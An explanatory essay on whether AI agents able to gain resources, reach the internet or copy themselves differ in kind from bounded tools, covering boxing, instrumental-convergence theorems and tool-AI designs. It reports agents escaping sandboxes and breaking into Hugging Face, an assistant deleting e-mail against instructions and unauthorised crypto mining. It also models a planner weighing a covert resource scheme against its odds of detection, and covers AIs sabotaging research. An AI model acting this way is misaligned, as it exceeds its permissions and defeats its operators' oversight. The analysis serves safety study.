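# Are AI systems that can gain resources and reach the internet a different kind of risk from bounded tools?

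## What bounds an AI system, and what it means to act beyond them

Every artificial intelligence (AI) system runs within limits. Its operator decides which machines it runs on and for how long, whether they connect to the internet, and whether a person checks its output before it has any effect. A *bounded system* is one whose operator has fixed its computing power, running time, network access and ability to change itself. A simple example is hospital software that marks possible fractures on an X-ray and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. Many systems on sale in 2026 have much looser limits. They can write and run programs, browse the web, send e-mail and buy things for the people who use them.

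Researchers disagree about how this loosening changes the risk. Some argue that a system able to obtain computing power or money, improve itself or reach the internet is dangerous in a different way from a bounded one, so methods for making bounded systems safe will not work on it. Others think the danger is the same kind, only larger. Researchers also disagree about whether a useful system can stay bounded for long. The question drew news coverage in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test at the developer OpenAI got past network restrictions and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly established.

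### Tools, oracles, agents and boxes

In this debate, a *tool* is an AI system that returns an answer or a plan and leaves every action to a person. An *oracle* has the same restriction, but the word refers to a highly capable system, often a hypothetical one far more capable than any human. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) describes an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". A car's navigation program is a tool, but it isn't capable enough to be called an oracle.

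An *agent* carries out actions in pursuit of a task and chooses the steps itself. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) found no consensus on which systems count as agents. They proposed four traits that come in degrees: how complex the system's goals are, how complex an environment it can handle, how far it plans and adapts independently, and whether it acts directly or only advises. In their hacking example, a chatbot that suggests code to a human scores low on direct action because the human decides what to use. A system that can win a staged hacking contest is further along the scale, and one that plans and carries out a real intrusion from a single high-level instruction scores high on all four traits.

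The same model can be used in a tool or an agent. A language model produces only text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in "scaffolding", a usually simple program that prompts the model with instructions for, say, operating a web browser, turns its text into commands and feeds the results back in. Toner and colleagues concluded that the gap between generating text and taking actions might be much smaller than people had assumed. Agents still performed poorly at the time. When participants at the May 2024 workshop asked one to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch.

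A *box* is the set of technical and physical barriers meant to keep a system within its bounds. It may be a machine with no network connection in a locked room, but far more often it is a "sandbox", software that stands between a program and the rest of the computer and blocks some of the program's requests. Building a box is a form of external control, which The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* contrasts with alignment, the attempt to make a system reliably pursue the objectives its developers intended. Much of a box's appeal is that, if it works, it contains the system regardless of the system's objectives.

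### From the confinement problem to the oracle

Computer scientists were studying how to confine programs before there were any AI systems that might have needed confining. Butler Lampson's 1973 paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem* considers a customer who gives private data to a service program that somebody else wrote. The customer wants the result of the calculation, and wants to be sure that the program passes the data to nobody. Lampson listed ways the program could leak it. The program could write the data to a file that the program's owner reads later, or hide some of it in the bill. It could also vary its use of the shared machine in a pattern, so that another program watching the machine's performance could read the data bit by bit. Lampson called routes of this last kind covert channels, meaning channels that no designer had intended for communication. They are difficult to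 close because almost any effect that one program has on another can serve as a signal.

Lampson's concern was an untrustworthy person behind the program. Later writers on advanced AI distrusted the program itself, which raised a new difficulty because an oracle needs at least one open channel to be useful, and its answers go to a person who can act on them. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in text conversations with volunteers who played its guards and had resolved to keep it in. He reported that the first two let him out. He did not publish the conversations, so the result shows little more than that this can happen.

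Later work on oracles, which are AI systems restricted to answering questions, usually starts from a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom in the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines*. They argued from the premise that human intelligence is probably not an upper limit for machines. A system far more intelligent than humans would have great power to shape the future according to its goals, which might be flawed. Since nobody had found a general way to guarantee good goals, they asked whether building an oracle instead would help, and examined various methods of controlling one. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

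### Four separate bounds

In practice, an operator sets at least four bounds on an AI system and can loosen any one while keeping the others. The terms "contained" and "boxed" wrongly suggest a single barrier.

The *bound on action* determines what the system may do besides answer. With this bound in place, the system can affect the world only through a person. The *bound on resources* covers computing power, running time and money. The *bound on network access* determines whether the system can exchange data with machines other than its own. The *bound on self-change* covers altering or copying the system. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run it. A system that can write to the file holding its weights could change itself, and one that can read the file could copy itself.

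Acting directly, reaching the internet and using a lot of computing power don't always occur together in ordinary products. A chess program acts directly by moving its own pieces, but as Toner and colleagues observe, such programs play in environments walled off from the real world. A chatbot with a search function reaches the internet but only answers questions. A weather model may run on a supercomputer for hours and still be a tool.

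The bound on self-change can also loosen without any system changing its own weights. Developers now use their models to write the software they use to build the next ones. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, from July 2026, cites Anthropic's disclosure that its model Claude had written over 80% of the company's internal code. People still decide what to train, but a model that writes and checks the code for its successor has some influence on what that successor will be like. Locking the weights file does not prevent that influence.

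### One route planner, loosened step by step

Suppose a delivery firm keeps a language model on one computer with no network connection. Each morning a dispatcher types in forty addresses, the model has one minute to propose an order of stops, and the dispatcher reads it and sends out the vans. All four bounds hold, so the worst the model can do is give bad advice that the dispatcher fails to catch.

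The firm then lets the model write and run code, so that it can search for routes instead of guessing at them. This removes the bound on action. The planner can now fill the disk or delete the customer list, and no one reads each command before the machine executes it. The other three bounds remain, so the damage is limited to one computer. But protection now depends on a working sandbox, which was unnecessary when the planner had no means of acting.

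Next the firm connects the planner to the web for live traffic reports, which removes the bound on network access. The model now reads text written by strangers, including any instructions planted in a web page. Data can leave too, even if the firm permits only reading, because each page request sends some information to the server, the kind of leak Lampson described. If the planner can also fill in forms and send messages, it can have effects offline. In an example from Toner and colleagues, a bot that manages a shop's stock and can act only online could still hire people through an online platform or order goods to an address. Web access also weakens the bound on resources, since some sites offer free accounts with a little computing power.

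A payment account removes the planner's bound on resources. The planner can rent servers, and its task gives it a use for them. Forty stops can be visited in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ different orders. Good methods avoid trying them all, but with several vans, delivery windows and changing traffic, more searching may keep finding slightly better plans for as long as someone pays for it. A spending cap of £50 a day would restore much of the bound, but it would be less effective if the planner could also earn money.

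Last, the firm removes the bound on self-change by giving the planner access to its own weights, perhaps so that it can tune itself on the past year's deliveries. On the original sealed computer, the planner could only have made a second copy on the same disk, which the dispatcher could switch off along with the first. With a network and a rented server, it can run a copy on hardware the firm has never seen. A planner that used its own income to keep such copies running, beyond any single party's power to switch off, would be a *sovereign agent*.

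The model was the same in every setting until that last step. The firm would have learned little about the later arrangements by testing the model alone at the dispatcher's desk, because most of what changed was outside the model.

### Breaking in, breaking out and the word "rogue"

Giving a system wider bounds is different from a system exceeding the bounds it has. Press reports in 2026 called nearly all cases of the latter "rogue AI". Oliver Sourbut distinguishes four types in the post *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (9 October 2026), arguing that without these distinctions people talk past each other and may overreact to some events while underreacting to others.

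*Breaking in* is gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's computers, by technical means or by trickery. The route planner would break in if it guessed the password of a traffic-data company. *Breaking out* is getting out of a contained environment, as when an agent gets through the filter on its sandbox while its weights stay on its developer's hardware. According to Sourbut, both have already happened. He calls *full escape* and *insider infiltration* hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". In a full escape, the system would come to run on machines beyond its developer's control. In insider infiltration, it would misuse access that an organisation had given it for its work, so it would not need to get past a barrier. Organisations have long used personnel security to deal with trusted humans who turn out to be untrustworthy. *I'm Sorry Dave (2025)* argues that personnel security and AI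 security have so far had no meaningful exchange, and that even human insider threats are hard to manage after decades of effort.

An AI system can break into other computer systems without breaking out of its own environment. Of the incidents disclosed by early August 2026, only the Hugging Face case involved a breakout, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. In cases that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed, an outside testing firm had given the models internet access by mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had given internet access on purpose.

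Some critics reject the word "rogue". An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) said that the agents in the Anthropic case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". A scholar of technology law, writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem*, argues that if people do not specify the limits of what software may do, they should not be surprised when it tries every option. This argument fits a planner that somebody connected to the internet by accident, because the operator had a limit in mind but never built it into the system. It fits the Hugging Face case less well, because the agents there got round existing network restrictions.

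A written instruction is a stronger bound than an unstated intention but a weaker one than a working barrier. *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026), from the cybersecurity news site Krebs on Security, describes an everyday case. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, had told OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on its user's own computer, to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her e-mail in bulk anyway. The UN panel warned more generally in its preliminary report that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", as quoted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*.

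### When a difference of degree becomes a difference in kind

Almost everyone in the debate agrees that the planner with a bank account is riskier than the planner at the dispatcher's desk. Whether it is "qualitatively different" depends on what the phrase means, and three tests define it in ways that we can check against evidence.

*Can the possible harm grow beyond what the operator first gave the system?* This test is about whether the harm can grow, not how large it is. A tool that advises a chemist on a poison may contribute to far more harm than an agent with £50 to spend. But the harm from the tool's answer depends on what the chemist already has, whereas the operator of an agent that can turn £50 into £500, and that into more servers, can't tell from the original £50 how much harm the agent could do.

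*Can the operator still stop it?* Yue could not stop OpenClaw from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on, which was within her reach. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, published in September 2026 by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts autonomously. If losing any one of these three abilities is enough, an assistant that ignores its instructions may already meet the definition. If people must have lost all three, Yue's assistant does not meet it. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, names three conditions that could together produce a loss of control: the system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment lets it do so. The four bounds in this section are all part of the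 environment.

*Does it need different kinds of safeguards?* The firm needs someone to check the routes from the planner at the desk. Once the planner runs code, it needs a sandbox, and once it has web access, it needs monitoring and careful control of passwords. Ordinary computer security already provides all of these. If copies might run on rented machines, the firm would also need help from parties it does not control, such as hosting companies and banks.

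The tests can give different results for the same program. A computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, spreads far beyond the computer where it was released, and its author usually cannot recall it. By the first two tests, it is different in kind from a program that stays on one computer. Yet defenders deal with worms largely by finding and patching vulnerabilities, and Sourbut judges that cybercrime as a whole, at a cost of trillions of dollars a year, is "largely manageable". Someone who expects the same methods to work for AI agents can accept that the harm may grow and that the operator may lose the ability to shut the agent down, and still think the difference is one of degree.

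## The case that AI able to gain resources is a different kind of risk

People who see a difference in kind usually begin by arguing that any system able to obtain more computing power or money has a reason to do so, whatever task its operator gave it. Omohundro (2008) made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", including drives to improve themselves, protect themselves, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it, which need not involve any feeling or urge.

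### Why a harmless task is little reassurance

The delivery firm's route planner would benefit from rented servers even though its task has nothing to do with money. A system proving a theorem or designing a drug would also do better with more computing power and the money to pay for it. Money and computing power are therefore *instrumental goals*, things worth seeking because they help with almost any other aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that highly capable agents with very different final aims would pursue many of the same instrumental goals.

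In Bostrom's best-known example, a powerful AI whose job is to make paperclips gathers resources until it is turning as much matter as it can into paperclips. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, describe a similar speculation by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, uses up the Earth to build supercomputers. The argument behind these extreme stories has only two premises, that more resources raise the chance of success and that the system chooses its actions for their effect on that chance.

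A bounded system's task is a fair guide to its danger, which is why a program that designs poisons needs more care than one that plans routes. If the argument is right, the task is a less reliable guide once both programs can expand, because both then have the same reason to gain servers and money and to prevent anyone from switching them off.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that we could predict that a capable system would gather resources, even if we couldn't predict how. They are responding to critics who object that nobody can predict what a system far more intelligent than humans would do. They compare the situation to chess, where a person playing a very strong program can't predict its next move but can be almost certain who will win. The prediction about resources has exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as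 possible.

### A budget of 100 units

Suppose the planner has 100 units of computing power each morning, which give it a 60% chance of finding a plan that meets every delivery window. It could use 20 units to gain another 200, perhaps by running paid work on the firm's computers. It would then have 280 units and a 75% chance of success. But the firm forbids such schemes, and if it detects one, it will shut the planner down for the day and the planner will fail.

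A planner that tries the scheme succeeds with probability 0.75 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of detection. This is better than 0.60 only if *p* is below 20%. At a 25% chance of detection, the scheme would lower the planner's chance of success to about 56%, so a planner that chooses the option most likely to succeed stays within its budget. At 15%, the scheme would raise its chance of success to about 64%, so the planner tries it.

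The planner has the same task and goal in both cases. A firm that watched it behave well for a year with a 25% chance of detection would have no warning of what it would do at 15%. That chance is also likely to fall as models become better at hiding their actions, unless monitoring improves as quickly. A planner with no way to expand never faces the choice. It succeeds 60% of the time, and the firm doesn't need to know how well its monitoring detects schemes.

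The risk worth taking depends on how much the extra resources would help and on what detection would cost:

| Chance of success now | Chance with more resources | Result of detection | Gaining resources pays while the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | The task fails | 20% |
| 60% | 75% | The planner loses the 20 units and has a 55% chance with the other 80 | 75% |
| 30% | 75% | The task fails | 60% |
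| 99.9% | 100% | The task fails | 0.1% |

The economist Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, explains Bostrom's argument that even an AI with a modest aim, such as making exactly one million paperclips, might not stop once it had made them. It could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it might go on using resources to check. But when success is already 99.9% certain, taking forbidden resources is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below one in a thousand. A modest aim therefore gives good protection while people can still catch and stop the system, and much less once they can't.

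The calculation also assumes that the planner gives no weight to the firm's permission. If staying within the budget were one of its goals, it might not take the extra units even with no chance of detection. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for this kind of deliberate counteraction.

### What the theorems prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to replace intuition with a mathematical model. They divide a universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, an agent distributes its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions are available there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent has a utility function, which gives each region's state a score, and its total score is the sum of these scores at the end. It always picks a strategy with the highest total score among those its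 resources allow.

Some regions may not affect the score at all, and the paper calls the agent "indifferent" to them. The agent could still have reason to use such a region if it offers a "cheap lunch", a course of action that yields new resources without permanently using any up. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually replace the energy used to make them. If the agent's existing strategy leaves enough resources idle to start the project, adding it can't lower the score. It raises the best possible score if the new resources let the agent do something better in a region that does count.

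Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent will tend to seize whatever resources are available. It will leave alone the part of the universe where people live only if its utility function gives some value to the state of that part, and even then it may interfere with the people there. They say that the theorems aren't mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. For other readers, the model is useful because its assumptions are explicit.

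The argument's most important assumption for this question is that extra resources can never hurt the agent. It assumes that every action has a certain result and that people in one region can't react to what the agent does in another. In the planner's budget, this means the chance of detection is zero, so any scheme that improves the planner's chances is worth trying. The more likely people are to notice a theft and respond, the weaker the conclusion becomes.

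Other critics argue that capable systems would have reason to behave well. Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall pointed out that cooperation and trade, like resources, are useful for almost any aim. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this, but in their model the agent trades only while trade brings in more than force would. We can extend the example of the planner's budget to compare the two. Suppose the planner may ask the firm for the extra computing power, the firm agrees half the time, and a refusal puts the firm on guard so that no secret scheme would work afterwards. Asking then gives a 67.5% chance of success, halfway between 60% without the extra power and 75% with it. The secret scheme does better only if the chance of detection is below 10%, down from 20% before. A legitimate way to get more resources can make theft less attractive, but it doesn't remove the reason to seek resources.

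Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They studied Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical setting in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They measured an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, on average, across many possible reward functions, each representing a different aim. They then asked which actions are best for most reward functions.

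Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to shutdown, and the right door leads to a room from which the agent can reach any one of three lasting outcomes. Each way of assigning four different rewards to shutdown and these three outcomes represents a different possible aim. The right door is the better choice for three-quarters of these aims, because it leads to the highest reward. If the room led to 100 outcomes, the figure would be about 99%. Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this result for environments with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut the agent down. Having more money often keeps more outcomes available in the same way, since £500 can buy anything that £50 can and more.

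### Trained models are not optimal agents

Both sets of theorems describe optimal behaviour, the best possible course of action for a given goal. Developers produce a language model by repeatedly adjusting its weights so that its outputs score better on the training tasks, not by working out optimal behaviour. The resulting model may plan badly, and it may not be pursuing the score at all.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment in which an AI kept collecting a resource it no longer needed. Researchers trained the AI to open locked chests in a virtual environment, where each chest used up one key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys worthless. It still gathered all the available keys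 before opening the last chest.

The experiment counts against applying the theorems directly to trained models, because an optimal agent that scored only by opening chests would have had no use for the spare keys. But the result is still a reason for concern. The AI had learned to collect keys as though they were valuable in themselves, so a trained model might gather resources even where they don't help it reach its goal. Training could also have the opposite effect, in that a model regularly penalised for exceeding its budget might stay within it even when exceeding it would help.

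Turner and colleagues counted possible reward functions when they wrote "most reward functions", but developers choose theirs deliberately and can include a penalty for taking resources. Their count is therefore not an estimate of how often real systems will seek power. It is still a reason not to assume that these systems will be safe by default, especially since choosing a reward function doesn't settle which goals a model learns, as the key-collecting AI shows.

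At least one trained agent has reportedly tried to obtain resources without permission. According to Hindustan Times, researchers found an Alibaba agent attempting to mine cryptocurrency in late 2025. One case can't show that the agent reasoned as the theorems describe. The theorems become more relevant as models get better at planning towards a goal, because their behaviour gets closer to the optimal behaviour the proofs are about.

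### Two warnings from 2026

At a public event in November 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked AI developers, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?", Hindustan Times reports. Doing so forever is very demanding. If the chance of losing control stayed at only 1% a year, the chance of keeping it for a century would be about 37%. The ability to gain resources makes the task harder still, because a system that is weaker than its operators when they release it might not stay weaker.

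Russell's question assumes that people will build such entities, which is disputed. As present-day evidence for his concern, he said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each hijacked machine could give the swarm more computing power and a base for reaching other machines. The agents could then do far more harm than the resources their operator originally gave them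 would allow.

Many security specialists doubted this. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who said taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Sabin also notes that Amodei gave few specifics, and that when the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI had turned off their safety classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous behaviour. Others in the industry were more worried. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said persistent swarms could already do many billions in damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers.

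The objection most relevant to resources came from Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Lee told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, but an AI swarm needs models and computing power. The provider of a commercial model can monitor the swarm and cut it off. If the swarm uses a model with freely available weights, somebody still has to pay for the computing power. Lee called these constraints a "leash" that defenders have never had on a botnet.

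The leash Lee describes is a limit on resources. His objection is strong if the swarm depends on a provider or a human attacker's budget, but weaker if the agents can earn money or steal enough computing power to run themselves. Amodei's essay gives a timetable of 6 to 12 months but doesn't estimate how much computing power the swarm would need or explain where it would come from, so the timetable is more a well-placed observer's worry than a calculated forecast.

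### Would an AI avoid building a stronger successor?

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, uses the case for AI risk to question one of its conclusions, that AI systems would try to improve themselves. Standard accounts treat self-improvement as another instrumental goal, since a more capable system would be better at almost anything. Salib points out that people have reason to worry about building a more capable AI because they don't know how to give it the right goals, and that an AI considering whether to build one would have the same reason. He uses words such as "fear" as metaphors, and the argument depends only on how a goal-directed system would act.

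Suppose developers reward an AI for making paperclips and it learns to value bending metal into the right shape. It then trains a more capable successor using the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster and learns to value casting. People who want paperclips might call this an improvement, but it is a disaster by the first AI's goals, because the successor will divert metal from bending and may disable the first AI to protect its own work. The first AI can't easily prevent this by copying its goals into the successor, because they are spread over billions of weights in a form that nobody knows how to read. If it retrained itself instead, its own goals might also change.

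Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising this danger, improving itself, and giving an improved system the goals it intends. He thinks AIs will most likely acquire them in that order because it runs from easiest to hardest. Most people can understand the danger, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved the problem of giving an AI the intended goals. He therefore predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs could influence it.

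Developments since 2024 show a gap in this prediction. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to help build the next generation. People still direct that work, and Salib excludes systems that people use as tools to improve AI, so this does not refute him. But an AI's reason to avoid self-improvement would do little to slow such progress unless the AI also refused the work or sabotaged it. Salib suggests that AIs might sabotage it by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. He thinks this could save people from building a dangerous successor, but it would also mean that the AI was already working against its developer.

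The argument applies much less to gaining money and hardware. Salib accepts that resources are useful for almost any goal. He describes improving one's own hardware as a limited and relatively low-risk form of self-improvement, because it involves no new training. He adds that it might require conspicuous steps, such as building a semiconductor factory, and that running much faster could still lead to new goals. But renting a server doesn't require building a factory, and holding money doesn't change a system's weights. Salib's reasoning gives the route planner a reason to avoid retraining itself, but no reason to turn down £500. Money and hardware are even more useful to a system that won't improve itself, because they are among the other ways it can do better.

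### An economic model of restraint

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, had reached a similar conclusion in a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation. He models a "jungle" economy in which the strong can take whatever the weak own. An AI begins with no strength and must spend resources to gain it. It keeps doing so as long as the next increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses.

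Suppose, using made-up numbers, that people own 100 units of resources in equal shares, and an AI must spend 25 units to become strong enough to rob everyone. If the amount it must spend rises with the square of the share of people it can rob, so that each step requires more than the last, the AI takes everything and is left with 75 units. If every step required four times as much, it would stop once it could rob half the population, taking 50 units and spending 25. So far, the model supports Omohundro, though it also suggests that increasing the resources needed for theft can limit how far an AI goes.

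Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining the strength to seize resources requires one of these specialists. That specialist would be stronger than the AI that switched it on and could take everything that AI owned. A paperclip-making AI that understood this would never switch one on, since it would end up with no paperclips. It would still be willing to switch on an AI that specialised in research, because that AI would have no power to seize anything.

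Gans acknowledges that this result depends heavily on the two assumptions. He writes that the danger would return if a single AI could learn to gain power while keeping its original goals. Salib calls the assumptions contestable. The Hugging Face incident also fits poorly with them, because the agents there broke into another company's systems without first building a stronger AI.

Even if we grant both assumptions, Gans's AI still gathers resources. It does so through voluntary trade, so he concludes that its existence can't make people worse off. That follows in his model, where nobody has to accept a bad bargain. But in a real economy, a company could profit from renting servers to an agent that then used them to harm somebody else.

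## The case for building AI as a bounded tool

The arguments about resource-seeking all concern systems that choose actions to reach a goal. Some people who accept those arguments conclude that developers should instead build systems that don't choose actions at all, or that have nothing to gain by going past their limits. Their proposals rely on different bounds, and each gives up something a freer system could do.

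### Explaining the plan instead of carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for building AI as a tool in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to build AI agents with goals friendly to people. LessWrong's *Tool AI* credits him with coining the term "tool AI". His argument, reprinted on a forum as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts with the example of Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another.

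Karnofsky compared the instructions that a tool and an agent would follow. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then describes the calculation to a person, including the best action, its likely intermediate effects and other actions that scored well, whereas the agent carries out the best action. The two can be equally good at planning, because they differ only in what they do once they have a plan.

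Suppose the delivery firm's planner generates the scheme to run paid work on the firm's computers. If the planner is an agent, it starts the work, but if it is a tool, it only prints the scheme at the top of its list of plans. The dispatcher, who knows that the firm forbids such schemes, then chooses the next plan down.

Karnofsky called it a category error to say that a program of this kind "wants" anything. Google Maps calculates which route is fastest, but it isn't programmed to make anyone arrive sooner, so it has no reason to mislead the user into accepting its top route. It might misinterpret a question and rank a poor option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery. He thought writers on oracles had overlooked this kind of program because they pictured an agent trapped in a box, whose goals its guards had to frustrate. He made a similar complaint about Omohundro's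 paper on AI drives, which excludes tools by defining an AI as something with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world.

The safety claim for this design rests entirely on the limit on action, which works only if programmers can separate calculation from execution. Karnofsky believed they could do so in nearly all existing software, and he suspected, without much confidence, that the same would hold for any intelligent system. Language models meet this condition only partly. If a developer leaves out the scaffolding that lets a model act, the model can only write. But no programmer wrote the step that explains the model's calculation to the user. The same weights produce both the calculation and the explanation, and developers commonly adjust those weights towards answers that people approve of, which can favour a persuasive explanation over an accurate one.

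Some critics told Karnofsky that a powerful tool would have to become an agent in order to improve itself or gather data. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, producing a new tool. If it needed more data, its output could specify what to collect and why, and people could decide whether to collect it. Other critics expected someone to build an agent anyway, to gain power before rivals did. Karnofsky answered that such a reckless programmer would be unlikely to apply a theory of friendly goals, so security measures would be needed to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the writer Gwern Branwen have since argued that useful tools would not remain mere tools.

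The main drawback is delay, because every action waits for a person. Readers who commented on the reprint gave driverless cars and high-frequency trading as examples of where the delay matters. A dispatcher has time to check one delivery plan each morning, but a person can't approve every steering adjustment a driverless car makes.

### Many narrow services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that general intelligence had to take the form of a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems with separate tasks do the work that other writers assigned to one general AI. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator would count as a service, even though it would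 need detailed knowledge of history, engineering and many other subjects.

In the workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) explains how narrow services could add up to general ability. AI research and development is a collection of tasks, and as developers automate more of them, AI helps to improve AI technology. Eventually the combined services can produce a new service for almost any job, and Drexler counts this ability as general intelligence. Technology can therefore improve rapidly without any one system rewriting itself, and people can inspect a new service before they use it.

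A delivery firm organised in this way might use several services, each of which would stop when it finished its task. One might forecast traffic, another propose routes and a third check the routes against drivers' legal hours. If the firm started to deliver frozen food, a development service would build a planner that took melting into account.

The safety of Drexler's design comes mostly from its limits on resources and running time. A service may still act, and Sotala counts some agents as services if they work in separate episodes. But a narrow task doesn't remove the reason to seek resources, as the example of the planner's budget shows. The design is safer only if operators enforce each service's budget and nothing with a long-running aim directs the services. A firm that added a manager service, with instructions to increase profits over the next five years and authority over all the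 others, would have built an agent out of services. The design therefore rules out open-ended delegation, so the firm can buy forecasts and routes but can't tell one system to make money and then leave it alone.

Drexler describes his account in his slides as mostly descriptive and only partly prescriptive, so we can also judge it as a forecast. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had diverged far from anything he had expected. That verdict is generous, because a single language model can now translate, write code and plan routes, work that his account divided among many systems. An operator can still give each use of that model its own task and budget, but the limits then come from the operator rather than from any narrowness in the model.

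### An agent with nothing to gain outside its room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) tried to design a general agent with no reason to seek power. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI, runs in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its output and gives it rewards. It works in episodes and chooses actions only for the reward they bring in the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and brings no further reward.

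Suppose BoMAI can earn 10 points in an episode by answering questions well. After earning 4, it finds a way to persuade the operator to rent it a thousand servers. The servers might help it earn far more in the future, but the operator has to open the door to rent them, which ends the episode. BoMAI counts only points earned within the episode, so it values the scheme at 4 points and staying in the room at 10.

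Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter contrast this with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent, which would eventually seek unlimited power to control its own reward. They prove that after enough episodes BoMAI becomes unambitious, meaning that it doesn't seek such power, with a probability that its designers can set as close to certainty as they choose. It also becomes at least as good at earning reward as a human mentor who sometimes takes over its work.

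The proof needs some strong assumptions. The room must prevent BoMAI from affecting the outside world while the door is shut. BoMAI learns by comparing possible explanations of how its actions lead to reward, and a correct explanation must be among them. Its design favours explanations that need little memory, so the proof also assumes that a false explanation in which reward depends on later events outside the room takes more memory to compute than a correct one. Without this last assumption, BoMAI might settle on a false explanation that fits everything it has seen in the room and still gives it a reason to influence the outside world.

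The result also describes BoMAI's long-run behavior. For the period before BoMAI becomes unambitious, the paper offers only informal reasons for confidence. For example, a human mentor could teach it early on that reward stops when the door opens. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), reaches the same conclusion and likewise acknowledges that BoMAI is not practical, comparing it to minimax, a method that could in principle play perfect chess by examining every line of play.

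The safety claim depends on both the sealed room and the short episode. With a longer horizon, the agent would have a strong incentive to get out of the room, and without the room, it could seize resources during the episode. The drawback is that BoMAI receives no reward for results that arrive after the door opens, such as a drug it designed curing someone. An answer that merely looks good to the operator receives as much reward as a correct one, so the theorem gives little assurance of honesty.

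### A predictor with no stake in its answers

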